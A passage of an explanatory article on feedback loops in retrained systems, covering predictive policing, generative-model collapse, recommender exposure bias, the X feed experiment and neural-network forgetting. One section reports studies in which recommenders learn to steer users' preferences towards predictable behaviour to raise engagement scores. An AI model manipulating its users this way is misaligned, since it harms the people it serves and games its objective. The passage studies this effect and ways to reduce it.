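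In the first run, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed them by downloads, most popular first, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. Comparing the two runs gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within a run, because the runs drew different people. Women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubted that this made much difference. A list sorted by downloads is about the simplest adaptive system there is, with no neural network and no attempt to persuade anyone.

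Researchers at MIT later reanalysed the data and, according to MIT News, found a clear quantitative indicator of quality. In their analysis, the download counts affected which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If that is right, popularity did not distort people's judgement of the songs they heard, and good songs failed because too few people played them. A low download count could mean either that people disliked a song or that they had skipped it.

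The outcome in each world would have looked sensible to someone who saw only that world. Salganik and colleagues point out that when people can see each other's choices, they seem to agree more, so success looks predictable in retrospect. The owner of a real service has data from only one world, with no others to compare it to.

### Patrols and crime records

Missing data do more damage when a system's decisions affect what data it collects next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record crimes in the places they patrol, and the software then uses those records to decide where to send police next.

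Ensign and colleagues' basic model of predictive policing is an urn in which each ball represents a crime record and its colour shows which of two neighbourhoods the record came from. Each day, one officer goes to neighbourhood A or B with a probability equal to its share of the records so far. If the officer discovers a crime, that neighbourhood gets another record. They generously assume that an officer discovers crime at the true local rate.

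If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, this is a slower version of Pólya's urn, because on some days no ball is added. The share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and the software never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike. If A happened to start with six records and B with two, A's long-run share of patrols would average 75%, even though A has no more crime than B.

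If the rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. With a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and 11% in B, this happens in favour of B with probability 1. Visits to B produce slightly more records, which lead to more visits, and nothing stops this at a fair split. But with a gap this small, the process is very slow. Starting from one record each, B would typically have only about four times as many records as A by the time A had a million, so over any realistic period early luck would matter at least as much as the difference in crime.

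Larger differences between districts can skew patrols within a few years. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, using estimates of daily drug use and gradually removing old records from the data. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier district. In the urn model, that share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those records don't depend on where the police are. By the paper's formula, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight would lower the busier district's long-run share to about 60%. That is quite close to the correct share, but the result depends on residents reporting crime at the true rate everywhere.

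Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the feedback loop by discarding some records. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance that a day adds a record for A is then $0.9 \times 0.1$ times A's crime rate, and for B it is $0.1 \times 0.9$ times B's. The patrol shares cancel out, so the records grow in proportion to crime. A similar method gives records less weight the more often an area is patrolled, just as survey statisticians give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

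The correction worked in the urn simulations. The researchers also applied it to PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other US cities used. They filtered the program's input and left the program itself unchanged. Without the filter, its patrol shares varied wildly from one simulated year to another. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right value.

The filter discards most of the discovered crimes when patrols are unevenly split, keeping only 18% of them at a 90–10 split between two areas with equal crime rates. It also cannot correct inaccurate records. If officers notice more crime in one neighbourhood than in another with the same true rate, the filter preserves that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by place and type of crime, and that the correction may fail without their assumption that crimes are discovered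 accurately.

### Retraining without exploration

Police and residents may want different things from a patrol, but retraining can go wrong even when a system and its users have the same goal. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

In one model, users adapt how they write prompts to what the AI does, and a prompt only partly reveals what its writer wants. The developers retrain "greedily", which means that each new version does whatever looks best on the data so far and never tries an alternative just to learn about it (exploration). The system may never reach the best equilibrium, in which users' habits and the AI's responses suit each other as well as possible.

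Early chance events can lock in a worse answer even when everyone shares the same goal. Suppose an assistant can answer a vague request in two ways. Answer A satisfies 50% of users and answer B satisfies 70%. The developers try each once and then always use the one with the better average. With probability $0.5 \times 0.3 = 15\%$, A succeeds and B fails. B's average is then zero, and A's can never fall to zero after its one success, so the assistant gives the worse answer forever. New data won't correct this, because they are all about A.

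Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in their model, retraining has a positive probability of settling on a poor outcome in every instance of the problem. That probability can be small. If the developers in the simple example began with 100 trials of each answer, A would have only about a 0.1% chance of being ahead. But greedy retraining never reduces the risk to zero, and a company that retrains for thousands of different kinds of request takes that risk thousands of times.

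They also found instances where the system ends up strictly worse than it began, which they call model deterioration. These instances form a "non-degenerate" set, so they persist when the numbers change slightly. Deterioration can happen in the simple example too. If the assistant had started by giving each answer half the time, it would have satisfied 60% of users, but only 50% after locking onto A. Developers therefore can't assume that the system will always perform at least as well as it did at release.

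Exploration is the obvious remedy, but it gives some users an answer that currently looks worse. Hardt shows that retraining can recover the right ranking despite strong feedback if signals are stable. This does not remove the problem, because the result assumes that the system keeps collecting data on every item.

### Models trained on selected outputs

Generative models, which produce text or images, can create this kind of loop without any ranking. A model makes several images, a user keeps a favourite, and the developers train the next version on the favourites. Users' tastes may also shift towards what the model has shown them.

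A version with only two kinds of image, cats and aeroplanes, is easy to calculate. Let $p_t$ be the share of aeroplanes that version $t$ produces. Each user sees two random images and keeps one. If the images are of different kinds, the user picks the aeroplane with probability $p_t$, because tastes follow exposure. Suppose also that a fraction $r$ of the next training set is real photographs, half of them of aeroplanes. Then

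$$p_{t+1} = \frac{r}{2} + (1-r)\,p_t^2\,(3 - 2p_t).$$

With no real photographs, a model that starts at 55% aeroplanes rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74% and 83%, and continues towards 100%. A model that starts at 45% falls towards 0% at the same pace.

| Real photographs in each training set | Long run from 55% aeroplanes | Long run from 45% aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 85% | 15% |
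| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A modest amount of real data makes the two possible outcomes less extreme, but both can still occur. Once real photographs make up at least a third of the training set, only one outcome is possible, whatever the starting point.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a general proof that early advantages can become permanent. Without real data, every item the model can produce has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that item and users have come to prefer it. The system settles on an item that has a large enough early advantage. When the share of real "reference" data is high enough, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

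Wei and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, the model moved towards cats instead. With 90% real pictures in each training set, both versions stayed close to an even mix. The researchers chose the starting preferences by hand, so the experiment shows that the outcome depends on the starting point but doesn't test the role of chance, which could supply the initial lead in a real service.

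The experiment's result is also far more encouraging than the theorem's. At the simulated users' strength of preference, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium only if the model generates fewer than about one in ten billion training examples, whereas the experiment succeeded with 10% generated data. Wei and colleagues say that their bound is conservative. It is not a practical guide to how much generated data to use, and the experimental result is evidence about only one set-up.

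*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives a much more usable condition by assuming that tastes vary between people but do not change over time. If users choose from $K$ candidates, a share of reference data above $1 - 1/K$ guarantees a single outcome, which means more than half for two candidates and more than 90% for ten. A smaller share may also be enough. Without reference data, the paper's model still converges, but a tiny change in what users like can completely change the result. For example, if users go from slightly preferring cats to slightly preferring aeroplanes, aeroplanes eventually take over instead of cats.

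Reference data remove the dependence on early luck by giving developers more control over the outcome, so someone has to decide what the data should contain. In another test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when real pictures, evenly mixed across classes, made up half of the training set. When the mix favoured the rarer classes, all four met the target with real pictures making up only a third of the set, at a slightly higher assumed cost.

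### Model collapse

Concern about models that train on their own output began with a simpler loop, in which nobody selects among the outputs. Researchers found that a generative model trained repeatedly on the output of earlier versions could lose variety and eventually produce distorted or meaningless results. They called this model collapse, a term since used for several different kinds of deterioration.

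A model can lose variety by chance. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of its outputs, and the next version trains on a random sample of 1,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the phrase. If the new model can produce only what it has seen, the phrase is then lost for good, and later versions can lose other phrases in the same way.

Early experiments often replaced the real data with generated data in each round. Later work found that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the real data in the training set, because a phrase in the original text then cannot disappear from the sample. Wei and colleagues compare five theoretical studies of retraining on user-selected output, including their own, and real data have a stabilising or protective role in all five.

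Preventing collapse may be easier than reversing it. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid found that retraining image generators on even small amounts of their own output produced highly distorted pictures, including for prompts not used in the retraining. When they retrained the damaged models on real images only, the models did not fully recover. The theorems about a single equilibrium do not cover such lasting damage, because they assume that each version fits its new training data perfectly, regardless of the versions before it.

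## Recommender systems trained on the choices they shape

Most recommenders give each item a score for each user and sort the items by score. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that many standard methods compute this score from two lists of numbers, one describing the user's tastes and the other describing the item. The score is the sum of the products of matching numbers. If a listener has 0.9 for jazz and 0.2 for metal, and a song has 0.8 and 0.1, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. In many systems the numbers have no such labels, because training derives them from past behaviour.

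The log of past behaviour contains reactions only to items the service displayed. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, call the resulting distortion "exposure bias". They note that a naive training method implicitly assumes that every user saw every item, so it treats unseen items as unwanted.

Suppose two songs are equally good, and 10% of the listeners who see either one play it. The service shows song A to 900 listeners and song B to another 100, so the log contains 90 plays of A and 10 of B. A method that counts everyone who didn't play a song as uninterested will estimate that 9% of listeners like A and 1% like B.

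If the service then displays the songs in proportion to these estimates, the next 1,000 listeners will again split 900 to 100 on average. As in Pólya's urn, nothing corrects the error. If the service instead always displays the song with the higher estimate, it stops displaying B. A's estimate then rises to 10%, which is correct, but B's falls to zero and stays there because listeners no longer have a chance to choose it.

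Dividing plays by displays would fix this example, since 90/900 and 10/100 are both 10%. It is not enough in a real service, which shows each item mainly to people predicted to like it. Plays also depend on the other items on the screen, so a decent song will get fewer plays next to a current hit than next to something dull. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) separates overexposure, where some items appear more often, from competition, where an item tends to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives.

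### Early simulations

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes to test the effect of retraining a recommender on choices it had influenced. When the recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then diverged again. When it retrained at every step, their choices overlapped more than they would have under ideal recommendations, and the extra overlap did not make the recommendations more useful. The users who benefited least from the system were generally those whose choices had converged the most.

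*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also models changing tastes. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item rose after a click and fell after an ignored recommendation. Every recommender tested, except one that chose at random, quickly narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

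These early studies used invented users and items. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real records. The "paradox" is a disputed finding that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the combined consumption of all users less varied.

One dataset contains Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 that American customers volunteered for research. After filtering, it has 1,021 users and 1,448 items, which seem to be types of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The other contains listening histories from the music site Last.fm from 2006 to 2008, with 366 users and 9,254 artists.

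Barlacchi and colleagues fitted each recommender to six months of real data and then simulated 24 months. On each simulated day, users consumed as many items as they really had that day, but the simulation determined which ones. The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the user chooses independently from a mixture of generally popular items (40%), personal favourites (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). At the end of each month, the recommender retrained on the accumulated choices. In the second year, it used the original data and only the latest 12 months of choices.

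The researchers tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, running each set-up five times. They compared eight algorithms. ItemKNN, the simplest, recommends items similar to those a user has already consumed. BPR learns to rank items that people consumed above items they did not. NeuMF, NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL use neural networks or the network of links between users and items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 add information such as age and product category.

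They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over the items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to one item. A higher value therefore means less variety. They also measured the overlap between the sets of items that different users consumed.

| Measure | Effect of higher adoption, compared after 24 months | Change over 24 months at a fixed adoption rate |
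|---|---|---|
| Variety within one person's consumption | Amazon: small changes, mostly upwards. Last.fm: a sharp rise | Falls in both |
| Variety across all consumption | Amazon: a clear fall for most algorithms. Last.fm: little change | Falls in both, at a slowing rate |
| Overlap between users | Amazon: more than doubles for three algorithms. Last.fm: rises by at most 15% | Amazon: rises. Last.fm: almost flat |

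The first row explains much of the disagreement about individual variety. In a made-up example, the average person's Gini coefficient rises over two years from 0.50 to 0.60 with low adoption and from 0.40 to 0.50 with high adoption. Variety fell in both groups, but the high-adoption group started with more of it. Someone who looks only at the final month will therefore see 0.50 with high adoption against 0.60 with low, and conclude that recommendations make people's consumption more varied. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported from Amazon data that the feedback loop increases individual diversity, but their 2026 paper revised that reading.

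The newer interpretation also has a problem. The researchers report the decline at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender can't have caused it. Part of the decline may come from the measure, which covers only items that a person has consumed at least once. For example, a shopper might buy coffee every month, along with one product that they have never bought before. If purchases accumulate, as the paper's definition implies, this shopper's Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 after six months to 0.47 after 30, although their habits have not changed. The simulation therefore gives good reason to distrust comparisons at a single moment, but much weaker evidence that recommenders narrow individual tastes.

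The evidence on popularity is stronger, because the adoption rate made a large difference there. With SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee, the most popular item in one comparison, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell 86%.

The effects varied greatly by algorithm. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR concentrated Amazon purchases the most, and only these three made users more than twice as similar. This may be because they recommended so few items. In an accuracy test that the researchers ran before the simulation, their top-ten lists covered only 2%, 4% and 7% of the Amazon items, while those of the other five algorithms covered between 39% and 71%. A developer could have noticed this narrow coverage before the feedback loop began. Accuracy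 would not have been a reliable warning, because BPR was the third most accurate of the eight on this data, and ItemKNN, which concentrated demand much less, was the second least accurate.

On Last.fm, the most popular music got more plays from people who already listened to it but gained almost no new listeners. The same feedback loop can therefore push shoppers towards the same products while leaving music listeners about as different from each other as before.

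### A field experiment on X

In simulations, researchers decide how users respond to recommendations. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) studied real users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X then offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow.

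The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to a chronological or algorithmic feed, and paid them to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the study, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and 3,759 had used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

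| Outcome, in standard deviations | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

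The first five effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. The significant effects are modest but not trivial. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The group used to test turning the algorithm off was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the lack of significant effects there.

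Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people saw and whom they followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and by conservatives than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer by news organisations. By the end, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. At that point, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher if they had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on.

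This would make the effect persist, because posts from accounts that a user found through the algorithm and followed keep arriving after the user turns it off. However, no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred this from different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusual. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference between the two experiments, but the researchers acknowledge that personality could still explain some of it.

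The experiment compares people who saw the algorithm's choices with people who did not. It is good evidence for the half of the feedback loop in which a system's outputs change its users' behaviour, but it can't show whether X's models changed in response to what the participants did. It also doesn't establish the size or direction of the effect on other platforms, or on X in another year.

In an earlier study, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. This is compatible with the X study, where turning the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on attitudes. Because the Meta study only turned the algorithm off, it leaves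 open whether the algorithm had already influenced people before the study began.

### When changing the user raises the score

A recommender can change its users as a side effect of showing them things. More worryingly, training may reward it for changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from a system whose developers score it on how well it predicts clicks. Such a system can score well by learning about its users or by steering them towards predictable behaviour.

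Whether training rewards a recommender for steering users' tastes depends on how far ahead the training objective extends. If the model learns only from the next click, a change in someone's tastes next month has no effect on what it learns today. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to steer hidden in such cases, and they showed that a seemingly innocent change to the training procedure can reveal it.

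In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to its score in the current round but subtracts 1 in the next, so always defecting averages −0.5 per round, while always cooperating averages 0. Cooperation represents any action that raises later scores by changing the future situation, which for a recommender could mean altering a user's tastes. Programs trained only on the current round's score learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained a large group of programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although the scoring rule was the same, because the copying favoured programs that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best results does something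 similar, even if each recommender learns only from the next click.

Krueger and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated news service, where reading about a topic increased interest in it and dissatisfied readers left. Copying the best-performing recommendation programs made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the makeup of the audience faster. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from its own past influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

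Other systems are designed to optimise for later rewards as well as immediate ones. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes training a recommender to maximise the total reward over a session of recommendations instead of the reward from the next one. A session is much shorter than the weeks or months over which tastes usually change, so this training alone gives the system little incentive to reshape them, but the incentive grows as rewards are counted over a longer period.

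In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences could change. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. A recommender that optimised for the long term pushed users towards one of these preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement. A short-sighted one pushed them less strongly and scored 5.71. When the researchers instead judged choices by the preferences users started with, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, because users were choosing things they would not have valued at the start.

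Carroll and colleagues reduced this effect by also rewarding the recommender for choices that users would have valued under their original preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The score based on original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this drop slight, but it is 30% and leaves engagement below that of the short-sighted system. Someone also has to choose which baseline preferences to use, and using the original ones would penalise a recommender for helping someone discover opera.

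All of this evidence comes from simulations. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built theirs so that the recommender would do better by changing users' preferences, and they noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The X experiment found that the algorithm raised engagement and shifted attitudes. It did not show that the shift in attitudes caused the rise in engagement or that training had rewarded the shift, so it does not provide that measurement.

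### Showing people things at random

The most direct way to correct exposure bias is exploration. If a service had displayed song B at random a few times after it disappeared, the log would have shown that listeners liked it as much as song A.

Showing random items reduces clicks immediately, while the benefits come later and often go to other users. For example, if the top recommendation gets a click 10% of the time and a random item gets one 2% of the time, using random items for 5% of displays lowers the average from 10% to 9.6%.

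Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured the benefits on a short-video platform with billions of users. The system they tested reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, and filled them with videos similar to what each user had watched before. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these slots and had to compete normally.

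An ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a product, would have missed much of the effect. Both groups would have drawn on the same videos, so a video that one group discovered would have become available to the other. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. With exploration, 119% more videos went on to get more than 100 positive reactions within a week, and 54% more reached 10 million within three months, so exploration was finding future hits as well as videos with a small audience.

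The researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a wider selection. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The researchers inferred that enlarging the selection would have the opposite effect, but warned that the gains may level off. In a separate six-week test, they added exploration to the ranking model by randomly varying its scores, more so where its predictions were less certain. Satisfaction rose steadily, so exploration does not always visibly lower satisfaction in the short term.

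A/B tests are also biased against new recommenders in general. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games company Roblox, point out in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that a new model usually has to learn from data that the existing model shaped, so it may look worse in the test than it would after a full release.

Exploration corrects the system's estimates of items, but it doesn't necessarily protect users. In the model Jiang and colleagues studied, users' tastes drifted slowly to extremes even when recommendations were entirely random. Adding some randomness to a recommender that otherwise picks the user's favourites could even speed up the drift, by uncovering the items that most strongly reinforce the user's interest in them. To counter the drift, Jiang and colleagues propose continually adding new items and limiting how often anyone sees the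 same one.

### Weighting by the chance of being seen

The other main correction is weighting, as with crime records from heavily patrolled areas. The service divides each user's reaction to an item by the probability that it would show that item to that user, without changing what it shows.

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 listeners are jazz fans. If everyone saw a certain jazz track, 50 of the fans and 90 of the other 900 listeners would play it, which is 14% overall. The service shows the track to 90% of fans and 10% of the others. It therefore reaches 90 people in each group, and the log contains 45 plays by fans and 9 by other listeners. Counting everyone who did not play the track as uninterested gives an estimate of 5.4%. Dividing plays by displays gives 54/180, or 30%, because half of the people who saw the track were fans. Weighting gives

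$$\frac{45}{0.9} + \frac{9}{0.1} = 50 + 90 = 140$$

plays per 1,000 listeners, which is the correct 14%.

Weighting can greatly change what a system learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the existing system displayed the worst items most often. Without weighting, the new system learned to choose each item in proportion to its value times its past display rate. It picked the best item only about 5% of the time and chose mid-value items most often. With weighting, it found the best item.

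The main drawback is noise. In the jazz example, each play by a listener who is not a fan counts as ten. If 12 of them had happened to play the track instead of 9, the estimate would have risen from 14% to 17%. The problem gets worse as display probabilities shrink. Raja and Vats simulated a service that was about 150 times as likely to show its most popular item as its least popular one. In 5,000 displays, the least popular item would appear less than once on average.

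A common way to reduce the noise is to divide by the sum of the weights of all displays instead of by the number of listeners. Suppose that by chance 110 listeners who are not fans see the jazz track and 11 of them play it. The plain method estimates 16%, while the adjusted method gives 160/1,200, or 13.3%, which is closer to the truth. Raja and Vats confirm that this makes estimates more stable but adds a small bias. Developers can also cap the weights, but a cap of 5 in the original example would lower the estimate to 9.5%.

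Weighting cannot correct for items that the service never displays, because there are no reactions to count. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) therefore recommends a small amount of random exposure to give every relevant item some chance of appearing. Weighting also depends on good records. If nobody logged what users saw, developers have to estimate the display probabilities, as *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) does, and errors in those estimates carry over into the weights.

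In a preliminary simulation with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made recommendations more useful and users' choices less alike. But the simulated users had fixed tastes. When a recommender has already changed what people like, weighting recovers their current tastes, including those they acquired from its earlier recommendations.

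## Why a small update can change a neural network's behaviour elsewhere

A neural network uses the same weights to produce every output, so an adjustment that corrects one answer can also change its answers to questions the new data didn't cover. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, adding a red ball doesn't change the number of blue balls. Companies depend on a network's ability to generalise, because a model that learned only the exact examples in its training data would be useless for new questions. But models generalise from unwanted lessons too, and developers don't choose which other answers change.

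### One training step

Let $f(x)$ be a network's output for the input $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the output changes as that weight changes. Training on $x$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\ell'(x)\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell'(x)$ is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the error grows as the output at $x$ rises. At any other input $x'$, the output changes by roughly the gradient there times the change in the weights:

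$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\ell'(x)\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

The last part is an inner product, the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and it measures how much the two inputs rely on the same weights. If this overlap is positive, the output at $x'$ moves in the same direction as the output at $x$. If it is negative, the output at $x'$ moves in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, the output at $x'$ does not change.

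All of these cases occur in a model with two weights. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $w = (1, 1)$, so that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is $x$. The training example is $(1, 1)$, where the output is 2 and the target is 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is $2 - 0 = 2$. A step size of 0.25 then changes each weight by $-0.25 \times 2 \times 1 = -0.5$, and the weights become $(0.5, 0.5)$.

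| Input | Overlap with the training example | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The model never trained on $(3, 0)$, but its output there changes by 1.5, more than its output at the training example.

The formula is exact here because the model is linear. In a real network the gradients change as the weights move, so the formula holds only for small steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a version for models that output probabilities, as a chatbot does for each next word. In this version, an update's effect on another example depends on how wrong the model was about the training example and how much the two examples overlap, with a correction because probabilities must add up to 1. *Discern Truth from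 Falsehood* (2026) applies this version to over-refusal, chatbots' tendency to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

An engineer can calculate the overlap between the gradients for any two inputs, but not for every possible pair. A million prompts make about half a trillion pairs, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, which Ren puts at around a trillion for GPT-4. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) notes that the full table of pairs may be infinite, and suggests training on a single example and looking at what changed. This method only detects changes in the model's answers to questions someone thinks to ask afterwards.

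It is hard to guess which behaviours an update will affect, because two inputs can overlap inside the network without having anything obvious in common. The effects of small overlaps can also add up. If 10,000 training examples each shift an output by 0.001 in random directions, the total shift will typically be about 0.1, but if they all shift it in the same direction, the total will be 10. A dataset with a consistent slant can therefore have a large effect on an output that each example barely changes.

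### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Suppose the two-weight model had previously learned that the output at $(1, 0)$ should be 1. One step on the new example cuts that output to 0.5, and further steps on the same example take both weights to zero, so the model loses the old answer. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys something the network learned before because nothing in the new data reinforces it.

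The model could have fit both examples. The weights $(1, -1)$ give 1 at $(1, 0)$ and 0 at $(1, 1)$, and training on the two examples in turn would eventually reach them. Netflix's mix of new and older data works the same way. But it protects only the behaviours that the older sample covers, and the developers may not have kept data for every behaviour they care about.

The type of training also matters. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the one-step formula to study forgetting in models that handle both images and text. It argues that these models keep more of their earlier knowledge when they train on a reward signal than when they imitate example answers.

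Besides forgetting old skills, a network can get worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), using reinforcement learning and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They turned ImageNet into a sequence of thousands of tasks. In each one, the network had to learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, starting with the weights from the previous task.

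*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023 preprint) reports that a network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th. The later figure is about the same as for a linear network, which can represent only simple patterns. The decline appeared with many network designs and training methods. Penalizing large weights reduced it substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights.

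One cause is that units can get stuck at zero. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example in the data, small changes to its weights no longer affect anything, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training stops adjusting them. Researchers have also linked the problem to growing weights and to changes in the curvature of the loss.

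Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. In their tests it maintained plasticity indefinitely, and they concluded that ordinary gradient-based training is not enough by itself. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, and looked for designs that keep some of this advantage without being limited to simple patterns. The subject is still open, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) approaches it from theory.

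It is hard to say how fast this would happen in a live service. Yandex Music, which releases new weights every ten minutes, makes 2,000 updates in two weeks, but its updates all serve roughly the same task, whereas the ImageNet experiment kept changing the categories. In both settings, a network's history affects how it will respond to new data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) cites earlier work on "primacy bias", in which early learning harmed later learning. This path dependence is in the weights, so it could occur even if the users' behaviour had none.

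### New errors in a better model

An update can raise average accuracy and still break cases that used to work. If a new version fixes 8% of cases and breaks 5%, accuracy rises by three percentage points, and someone who sees only the average won't know about the 5% that broke.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these new errors "negative flips". They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If the disagreements were evenly split, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of images with no gain in accuracy. Upgrading from AlexNet, an early network, to a far more accurate one still caused new errors on about 3% of images.

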